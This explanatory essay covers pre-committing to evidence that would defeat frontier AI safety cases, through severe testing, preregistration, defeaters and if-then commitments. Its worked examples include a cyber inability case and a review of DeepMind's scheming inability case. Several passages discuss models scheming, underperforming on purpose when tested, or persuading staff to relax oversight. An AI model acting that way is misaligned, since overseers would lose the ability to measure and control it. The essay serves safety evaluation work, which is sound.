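# Stating in advance what evidence would show a deployed AI model is unsafe

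## Why say beforehand what would count as evidence of danger

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, then use the results to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Stating the evidence against this argument in advance means writing down, before the results are in, which test scores, incidents or discoveries would show that the argument is wrong, and what the company will do if one turns up.

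A company that decides what a bad result means only after seeing it can explain any result away. Suppose a chatbot outscores most professional virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The company could conclude that the chatbot is dangerous. It could also conclude that the questions were too easy, that the answers had leaked into the training data, that answering questions is very different from growing a virus, or that the chatbot's filters will prevent misuse. Any of these may be true, and such explanations are often good ones, which makes the problem hard. But a company with a launch date and rivals has a strong motive to look for them after a high score, when it would not have looked for reasons to distrust a low one.

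### The main terms

Take an imagined chatbot, ready for public release, that might be able to help someone without training make a biological weapon.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The wording derives from a British defence standard, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes in its own work on safety cases. In the chatbot's safety case, the company might argue that novices who use it get no closer to a weapon than novices with a search engine, and cite a trial that compared the two groups. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Their example of an objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand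 or more people below one in ten million. Nobody can measure a probability that small directly, so the argument has to rest on intermediate claims that can be tested and that evidence could refute.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a safety case. It would be a defeater, for example, if the novices in the chatbot trial had one afternoon with the chatbot while a real attacker would have months. A *defeating observation* is a result or event that the company has said beforehand would show a stated claim to be false or unsupported.

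A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on severe risks from all its most capable models. The chatbot's maker might promise in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons. The framework sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold could be "able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon". Nobody can test this by having novices make a real weapon, so the company needs a *tripwire*, a specific measurement with a cut-off that triggers a stated action. For example, the company could stop the release if novices with the chatbot finish more than 30% of a harmless stand-in exercise. An *if-then commitment* states what the company will do if a model has a certain ability. Here, if the chatbot can guide a novice, the company will not release it until skilled testers have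 tried to get such guidance out of it and failed.

### Severe tests

The best-developed account of why timing matters comes from the philosophy of statistics. Deborah Mayo has argued for decades that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has survived a *severe test*, one it would probably have failed if it were false. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) states that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done that could have refuted it. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) defines severity as a probability, roughly how likely the test was to expose a flaw in the claim if there was one.

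Suppose the chatbot is dangerous and any single test has a one-in-five chance of missing this. A company that names one test in advance and abides by it will wrongly clear the chatbot 20% of the time, so the severity is 80%. If the company instead runs five independent tests and relies on whichever looks most reassuring, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the severity drops to 33%. In both cases, readers of the published report see one test with a reassuring score. Real tests share blind spots, so the severity would still fall, but by less than in this example.

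The same five tests can also be far better than one if the company commits beforehand to stop when *any* of them raises an alarm. A dangerous chatbot then gets through only when all five miss, which happens about three times in ten thousand, though there are also more false alarms on harmless models. Changing only the rule for reading the tests raises their severity from 33% to above 99.9%, but a rule chosen after the scores are in is worth very little.

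Scientists can fix the rule first through *preregistration*, in which a researcher files dated hypotheses and a plan of analysis before having access to the data. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, Mayo gives two reasons for doing this. It protects the error rates on which the test's logic depends, and it lets other people check whether the researcher protected them. The second reason applies directly to AI companies, whose critics rarely see the tests left out of the report.

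Statisticians disagree about whether it matters that a hypothesis was stated before anyone saw the data. On one long-standing view, the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so it makes no difference when someone thought of the hypothesis. Mayo replies that a researcher who can keep searching or keep sampling will reach false conclusions more often, whatever the ratio of those probabilities. The dispute matters less than it may seem for an outsider reading a company's safety results, because even the first view requires all the data, and selective reporting withholds some of them.

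Mayo also insists on an exception. She once found a dent in her 1976 Camaro and looked for a car whose tail fin fitted it. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it, but the test was still severe because a perfect match was practically impossible unless that type of fin had made the dent. The equivalent for the chatbot would be a transcript in which it guides a poisoner through a working recipe, which would be damning even if no one had predicted it. A list of defeating observations is therefore a minimum, and a company that ignores an alarming event because it was not on the list is wrongly treating the list as complete.

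### Whether preregistration works

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one American public institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome in advance, 17 (57%) showed a benefit. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all of them preregistered, 2 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main finding under the old rules. Other things changed around 2000 as well, and Kaplan and Irvin consider, for instance, whether fewer good drugs were reaching trials. But such changes do not easily explain the 12 trials with positive results on other measures.

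The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. They also cite earlier work on *registered reports*, a stricter form in which reviewers examine the plan before anyone collects data. In that work, the share of positive results was 44%, against 96% in ordinary papers, though the two sets of papers were not matched.

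These results suggest that writing the plan down does less than having somebody else hold the researcher to it. That is a concern for AI, where companies mostly set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Even writing the plan down is rare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software wrapped around a model affects its measured safety, describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration matters because, in that study, the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a step towards outside enforcement. National AI safety institutes would keep a secure register, and independent reviewers would check each study's methods before data collection begins. A company that wanted to report "no meaningful help to attackers"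 would have to show that the effect fell inside bounds it had set beforehand; failing to find a significant difference would not be enough.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. The explicit practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). By the time *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) surveyed British practice, it had spread to civil aviation, defence, railways, petrochemicals and car-making. Accidents drove much of that spread. The method's best-known failure also happened in Britain.

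On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Fuel had come into contact with a hot pipe in a bay that had no fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was meant to find hazards of this sort. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss, largely explains how the safety case missed this one.

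The people who prepared the safety case mostly assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. Haddon-Cave writes in the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces, that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The fatal fire hazard, H73, was among those left open, and the Ministry of Defence's project team later rated it "Tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

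Haddon-Cave (2017) generalised the point eight years later in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that too many military safety cases were self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that a platform was safe and did not examine what might make it unsafe. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and called them invaluable when properly used.

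In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. If the safety case had listed a ruptured duct as a reason to reopen the assessment of the fire hazard, the engineers could have looked up what the rupture meant instead of having to work it out. They might still have failed to act on it, just as the project team failed to follow its own safety management plan.

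Critics of the method have built on cases like this. Nancy Leveson, whom *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls probably the most prominent of them, has suggested that safety cases may do harm, apart from their cost. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases help. As a remedy for AI, AISI proposes requiring a search for evidence that the system is *not* safe, along with grounds for trusting the search, such as proof that the people trying to break the safeguards were capable and well motivated.

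### If-then commitments

The second tradition began within AI and is very recent. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, on policies that would tie the precautions around a model to its abilities. Companies began publishing such policies late that year, and in September 2024 Karnofsky described their parts in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

A commitment starts by naming an ability that would call for extra protection. Karnofsky calls this ability the "tripwire"; in the terms above it is a capability threshold. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The company then commits to safeguards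 under which it may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may keep it at all only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Since tests are imprecise, Karnofsky would also leave a *buffer*, so that the response begins when a model comes near the threshold.

Karnofsky argues for committing early because people who think dangerous models are imminent and people who think they are decades away can then agree to the same commitment. The second group expects to do little more than run the tests. Agreement is much harder to get once a particular model has a score and a delay would cost money. Early notice also gives the company time to build safeguards it may need.

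He acknowledges that testing will probably never fully rule out that a model has a given ability, that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. Developers soon ran into the first of these problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

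The table compares a safety case, an if-then commitment and a tripwire.

| | What it covers | When the company writes it | What it triggers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Every claim on which one system's safety rests, in one setting | Before deciding whether to release that system | A decision to release, restrict or hold back | Dangers its writers never went looking for |
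| If-then commitment | Whether any of the company's models has reached a named ability | Ideally before the model exists | Named safeguards, or a delay until they are ready | Dangers that do not depend on that ability; slow build-ups of small harms |
| Tripwire | One score, rate or kind of event | Before the test, or before release | The action attached to it | Whatever the measurement does not pick up, including ability that a weak test failed to draw out |

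Tripwires, if-then commitments and safety cases depend on one another. Without a tripwire, nobody can tell when the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. A company can also keep every promise in its framework and still be unsafe if the thresholds are in the wrong place, so Buhl and colleagues want the company to justify its thresholds in the safety case, as well as report that the model is below them.

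### Abilities, safeguards and behaviour

A model can be unsafe because of what it can do, because its safeguards fail, or because of how it behaves of its own accord. Buhl and colleagues describe three corresponding arguments for safety: the system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, it has effective safeguards, or it will not use its abilities to cause such harm.

Each line of argument needs its own set of observations that would defeat it. The claim that the chatbot is not able enough to be dangerous would be undermined if novices did markedly better with it than without it. That trial would not test the claim about safeguards, which would be undermined if a tester or customer got forbidden help despite the filters. The claim about behaviour would be undermined if, for instance, the chatbot offered dangerous help that nobody asked for, or did badly on purpose when it could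 tell that it was being tested. Deliberate underperformance would also weaken the first claim, since a low score from a model that holds back is not evidence of low ability.

The distinction matters most when a company changes its argument. If the novice trial goes badly, the company can still release the chatbot by arguing that its filters make it safe, and that may well be the right decision. But this is a new claim that the trial didn't test, and the company needs to say what evidence would show that claim to be false before the testers start testing the filters.

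## Finding what would defeat a safety case

A company can name the evidence that would overturn its safety argument only if it knows what the argument depends on. Safety engineers work this out by writing the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and asking how each part could be wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed *eliminative argumentation*, in which engineers gain confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* starts from an ordinary argument for safety and adds strict rules for handling doubts about it.

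### The procedure

For the imagined chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon, the work would go as follows.

1. State the top claim, with its setting and limits. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague for anything to refute. A better claim is that from March to August 2027 the public version, with web search and its current filters, will not enable a person without training to make a biological weapon. That tells a reader which system, users, harm and months the company is vouching for.
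2. Break the claim into smaller ones. The company might claim that the chatbot knows too little to guide a novice, and that nobody outside can add the missing knowledge. It should also write down the assumption that joins these to the top claim, which Assurance 2.0 calls a *side-claim*. Here the assumption is that a novice could not benefit from the chatbot in any other way.
3. Attach evidence to the lowest claims, such as the novice trial, and explain why it supports them.
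4. Ask what would make each claim, each item of evidence and each inference fail.
5. Turn each answer into an observation that somebody could make. "The novices may not have tried hard enough" becomes "novices with a month to work and a cash prize finish more than 30% of the stand-in exercise".
6. Record what became of each doubt. The company may have eliminated it, accepted it as a *residual doubt* too small to change the decision, or decided to watch for it after release.

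Under the rule in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), until somebody has investigated a doubt, or defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developer must change the argument or the system, unless it judges the flaw insignificant and openly accepts it. If the investigation refutes the defeater, it stays in the file as a note for later reviewers who may have the same doubt. Under this rule, the top claim of the Nimrod's safety case would have been unsupported because many hazards were still open.

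The rule does not address doubts that nobody has thought of. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest searching for them in stages. First, the team that wrote the case imagines that the case has failed and asks why. Then colleagues who had no part in writing it attack it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer's bias is tolerable because a prosecutor has the opposite bias. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

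### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For the chatbot, it could be a transcript in which a novice gets working instructions. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives an engineering example, in which the presence of a hazard contradicts the claim that a system is safe. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as finding that novices who were supposed to use only a search engine had secretly used another chatbot. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the step from evidence to claim. The novice trial's short length is one such reason, and it would remain even if the trial had been faultless.

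Sorting doubts this way helps because each kind has a different remedy. If a company's claim is rebutted, it has to fix the model or withdraw the claim. If the evidence is bad, it can repeat the test. If the inference is undercut, it needs a different kind of test or a narrower claim, and repeating the original trial with more people won't help. Undercutting defeaters are also the easiest to overlook, since nothing in the data looks wrong.

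Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* uses doubts of this sort to measure confidence. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one can establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. The engineer tries to refute the statement that a system is unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe.

Bloomfield and colleagues compare the two approaches using a newly installed electric light. The ordinary argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the light works. The eliminative argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty and lists the ways it could be. Any one of these faults would make the claim true, so the electrician has to rule them all out, and the conclusion depends on how complete the list is. Bloomfield and colleagues then point out that all three parts might work today and fail soon afterwards, which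 the ordinary argument doesn't address because it covers only the present. A company makes the same mistake if it tests a model with today's tools and vouches for it for six months.

They prefer to build the positive argument first and then challenge it with defeaters, though their software allows both approaches. It is less clear how much confidence a company gains by refuting a doubt. Goodenough equates confidence with the absence of doubt, so confidence grows with each doubt eliminated. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater makes a case stronger than it was before anyone raised the defeater, or only restores its earlier strength. Mayo's account of severe tests suggests that the company gains confidence to the extent that its investigation would probably have confirmed the doubt if the doubt had been right, so clearing even fifty doubts with cursory checks adds very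 little.

### The argument that a model cannot help cyber attackers

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template that Goemans and colleagues had written for an *inability* argument, which holds that a model could not cause some harm even without safeguards. They filled in the template with invented evidence, deadlines and probabilities. The work dates from February 2025 and is useful now as an example of method, but it is not evidence of what later models can do.

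The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it. One is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

A company can test the claim about conventional attacks. In the template, the evidence includes tasks on software vulnerabilities, on which the model scored no higher than a baseline set at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. But evaluators under pressure may have biased the choice of tasks, which would undermine the evidence. An average score could also conceal one strong skill that attackers need, and attackers could improve the model with tools or data the company has never seen. Either possibility would undercut the inference from a low score to the claim that the model is no help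 to attackers.

Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not yet exist, so for new attacks the argument relies on detecting them and reacting quickly. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the company detects any new type of attack within one day, revises its safety case within five more, and takes the system offline within another day, for a total of seven. The rest of the argument is that no new type of attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so one that used AI would not either.

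Barrett and colleagues give two main defeaters for this argument. The first is that an attack could go undetected for many weeks, as new types of attack made without AI have done. They consider this doubt quite likely to hold, since hackers work hard to avoid being noticed. The second is that executives who faced real losses might ignore the shutdown procedure, even though the company's evidence includes a successful rehearsal of it. They also note that the argument counts only monetary harm.

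The company's seven days also begin with the attack, while the historical ones begin with its detection. If past attacks did most of their damage before anyone noticed them, the historical record would look reassuring only because it leaves out that damage. This mismatch is an undercutting defeater, and a reviewer can find it without any data by asking what assumptions each inference depends on.

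If the company wants to accept slow detection as a residual doubt, it must estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe. But it adopted monitoring because it could not describe those attacks. Barrett and colleagues think this difficulty may be common in AI safety cases. They suggest putting more weight on resilience arguments, which claim that society could withstand an attack the company failed to foresee.

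### Putting probabilities on the argument

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be. For the seven-day argument they gave a probability to each of the three lowest claims, given its evidence, and to each of the four side-claims. If all seven must be true and are independent of each other, their probabilities can be multiplied:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

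A more cautious method counts one minus each probability as a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from one. Here the doubts come to 1.5, so the method guarantees no confidence at all. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven would need a probability of about 99.3%. This example is a small fragment of a case, and a whole case made of ten independent fragments, each at 95%, would come to about 60% overall.

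Someone also has to supply the probabilities. In the *Delphi method*, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them forty roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates converged. The researchers tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

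They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the template. Seven received between 62% and 73%. For example, the panel gave 73% to the concern that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation, and 67% to the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model would scheme to defeat the fine-tuning meant to draw out its abilities, received 19%. Ten repeated runs produced similar figures.

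That stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fifty experts were all the same model. They shared the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The panel's good calibration may be largely due to caution, since it gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. A forecaster who always gives the average rate is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The probabilities for seven quite different doubts ended up within eleven percentage points of each other, which fits this explanation.

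Barrett and colleagues have their own doubts about the arithmetic. The claims are not really independent, because the same budget and staff may serve both monitoring and shutdown. Each added claim also lowers the total, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but that brings back the subjectivity the numbers were meant to reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute figures and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of such methods and one a positive view.

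Rough comparisons may still be good enough for deciding which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would begin with any defeater that attacks the logic of the argument, and go on to those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. They would rank the rest by a score:

score = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort to investigate

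Each term can also carry a weight. With equal weights, slow detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38, and the ignored shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85, so the company would look into detection first. The formula is crude, because in both cases the probability is about ten or twenty times the gain in confidence, so the gain hardly affects the ranking. Barrett and colleagues advise checking how much the order depends on the weights. But with this formula the company does start with doubts that are probably right and easy to check, where it is likely to find a reason to stop the release soonest.

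### Five doubts as dated observations

The doubts in the template are not yet specific enough to check. For example, "Serious attacks may go unnoticed" is true of every model, so a company can write it down without committing itself to anything. The table restates five of the doubts so that an outsider could check them, using an imagined model due for release on 1 March 2027. The dates and cut-offs are invented, and real ones would depend on how often each test gives a wrong answer.

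| Doubt | Observation that would confirm it | Kind of defeater | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators biased the choice of tasks | By 15 February 2027, an outside laboratory picks its own vulnerability tasks and the model beats the apprentice baseline on them | Undermining | Before release |
| The average conceals a strong skill | By 15 February 2027, a breakdown of the company's results puts the model above the baseline in any one category of task | Undercutting | Before release |
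| Executives would not shut the system down | In an unannounced drill by 15 February 2027, the company needs more than 24 hours to approve and prepare a shutdown | Undercutting | Before release |
| Attackers can improve the model | By 31 August 2027, an outside team adds tools or further training and the released model beats the baseline | Rebutting | After release |
| New attacks go unnoticed | By 31 August 2027, investigators find a new type of attack that used the model and that the company took more than a day to detect | Rebutting | After release |

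Each doubt has a deadline because the company could otherwise keep it "under investigation" indefinitely. If a deadline passes and nothing has been found, that is evidence that the model is safe only if somebody was looking. For example, the absence of the fourth observation is weak evidence unless capable outside teams had the access and money to try.

One doubt in the template can't be handled this way, because victims of serious attacks may never disclose them, and an undisclosed attack can't alert the company. The company has to either openly accept this as a residual doubt or rebuild the argument so that it no longer depends on hearing about attacks. Assurance 2.0 does not permit the company to accept the doubt if it is large.

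### Google DeepMind's case and the outside review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a real safety case. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the case, each for about a day a week over three months. The review has the same lead author as the cyber study, and Bloomfield is also an author, so the reviewers measured DeepMind's work against standards that one of them had helped write.

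DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. DeepMind tested the model on tasks that required acting covertly or working out and using facts about its own situation. The model did poorly, so DeepMind concluded that it was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming.

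The review lists about twenty defeaters, and DeepMind had already named half of them.

| Part of the argument | Doubts DeepMind named | Doubts the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim | None | Its wording covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | None | The model's surroundings can supply what it lacks, for instance through information in its instructions or overly broad access |
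| Oversight that works on people will work on AI | AI may act faster, have more opportunities or have some superhuman skill; companies may oversee it less closely to save money | Nobody has shown that the oversight works in practice |
| The tests show that the model lacks the abilities | Tasks may be too hard or too specific; the model may underperform on purpose; human comparison scores are few and noisy | The tests mostly cover the bare model without the tools and memory it would have in use; the pass mark is arbitrary |

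DeepMind was candid about its tests and oversight. The doubts it missed are mostly about how the parts of its argument connect, and the most serious seems to be about the model's surroundings. DeepMind reasons that a model is safe if it lacks at least one of two abilities, situational awareness and stealth. But a model without situational awareness could be told what it needs to know, and one without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

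The reviewers also dispute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software deployment. The Knight example is weak because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was reasoning about deliberate sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike incident refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, and a misaligned model with the same access could presumably do as much damage.

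Barrett and colleagues find that the test results moderately support the claim that the model was not reliably good at the particular tasks DeepMind set, but only weakly support the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

The reviewers' complaint about expiry is the most relevant to stating evidence in advance. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but named no measurable result that would end that coverage sooner. The case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and AI developers are working to improve some of these because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also object that DeepMind listed defeaters for its own case without estimating the risk each one left or explaining why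 that risk was acceptable. DeepMind did much of step four in the procedure above, but little of steps five and six.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment decisions, which a research paper should not have to meet. They call the case unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They could review it only because DeepMind had published its argument, tests and doubts. A single round of comments took about four person-months, and they leave open whether a review could be fast enough for a company in a hurry to release a model.

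### Criticisms of safety cases for AI

Some safety engineers think the problem starts earlier, when developers wait until a model is finished to write its safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea of the safety case but not most of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They keep a log of hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and make somebody responsible for accepting the remaining risk. AI researchers mostly argue at release that a model is safe because testers have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests without a crash are only one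 part of this.

They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that this justification fails if the researchers don't also adopt those industries' methods. For the chatbot, following those methods would mean first examining whether the developer removed hazardous material from the training data, then how it trained the model to refuse, and then what risk remained for the filters to handle. Each stage would have its own observations that would defeat the safety case. For example, an audit might find dangerous documents still in the training data months before anyone could run a trial with novices.

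The best reply is that an aircraft's designers choose its properties, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training. Tests of the finished model therefore have to provide more of the evidence than a test flight does. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and they acknowledge that AI researchers test rigorously and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss a system's whole life. Established safety practice can also fail, as the loss of the Nimrod showed. But the critics are still right that developers should record the decisions they make during training.

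A more pessimistic argument is that companies are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for the systems that most need them. Suppose a company has built an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and wants to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. It would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers, which would be extremely difficult within a few years. It would also have to address scheming. Even if unusually favourable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, other safeguards would have to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of twelve to meet the target. The company might well be unable to show that the risk is below 0.25% even if it is.

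A company would be unlikely to stop after a bad test result. A pause of several years would leave it unable to compete, and a company that believed it was more careful than its competitors could argue that pausing would make the world less safe. On this view, building tests for a safety case is largely wasted effort if a bad result would not change anyone's decision.

That is a strong argument against expecting *high-assurance* cases, and OpenAI's adoption of safety cases in 2026 does not weaken it, since adopting the format is much easier than meeting so strict a standard. It is a weaker argument against trying to write a safety case. A company that tries and fails ends up with a list of the doubts it could not eliminate, which its staff, its customers and governments can all use. Feakins and colleagues make a similar reply to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers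 should concentrate on collecting evidence. They think the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Evidence of danger can also be much easier to get than proof of safety. A single confirmed attack that succeeded only because of the model's help would refute the claim that the model cannot help attackers, but no number of failed attempts would prove it. So a company that cannot make a high-assurance safety case can still publish a list of observations that would show its model is dangerous, and say what it will do if one occurs.

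## Setting a capability threshold

A company that argues its model is not capable enough to be dangerous has to say what level of capability would be dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies had given little explanation of how they chose their thresholds. He did not blame the companies, since a thorough study of every threat might have taken years. But without the reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether a threshold is set at the right level.

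### From a threat to a threshold

To set a threshold, a company names a harm, works out who would cause it and how, and finds the step where a model's help would matter. It then asks how much help would be too much for existing safeguards.

Companies differ widely on how bad the harm has to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, set its limit at a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would count under xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's.

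The choice of attacker matters because different attackers lack different kinds of expertise. Karnofsky thinks an expert could plausibly make some catastrophic weapons on a modest budget with materials that are not especially hard to get. A novice's main obstacle is therefore a lack of expertise. A state weapons programme already has trained staff and may lack only the field's few top specialists. A model as good as an ordinary expert could greatly improve the novice's chances but do little for the state.

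The next task is to list the steps of the attack and find the one that stops most people. Suppose making a weapon takes four steps, and a novice working alone has a 50% chance of managing each of three of them and a 1% chance of managing the fourth. The overall chance of success is about one in 800. A model that makes one of the easier steps certain doubles that chance, but a model that raises the chance of managing the hard step to 50% multiplies it by fifty, to one in sixteen. So the threshold should describe help with the hard step. Few companies publish this analysis. Of the twelve whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied, only Meta and xAI gave concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The most detailed was xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

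How much help a model can safely give depends partly on conditions outside it. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders carefully, a novice with excellent advice from a model might still fail. If equipment became cheaper or attackers became more skilled, the same model would become more dangerous. A company therefore needs to keep checking the assumptions behind its threshold, but Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less on monitoring such changes.

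### What makes a good threshold

Karnofsky wants a threshold to describe an ability that could appear fairly soon and would plausibly add to the risks society already faces. The potential damage must be very large, by which he means a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The damage must also stay large after society has reacted. A model that was very good at fraud might fail this requirement, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

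The safeguards have to be difficult to build, since a company can install an easy one as soon as the risk seems real. Finally, the threshold has to be worded clearly enough to guide the design of a *limit eval*, Karnofsky's name for the hardest capability test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.

OpenAI uses five criteria. Like Karnofsky, it requires a plausible path to severe harm and an ability that tests can measure. It also requires that the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and that it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A threat that grows slowly enough for society to correct it would therefore not qualify.

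Karnofsky applies his criteria to six candidates.

| Ability | Main danger | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
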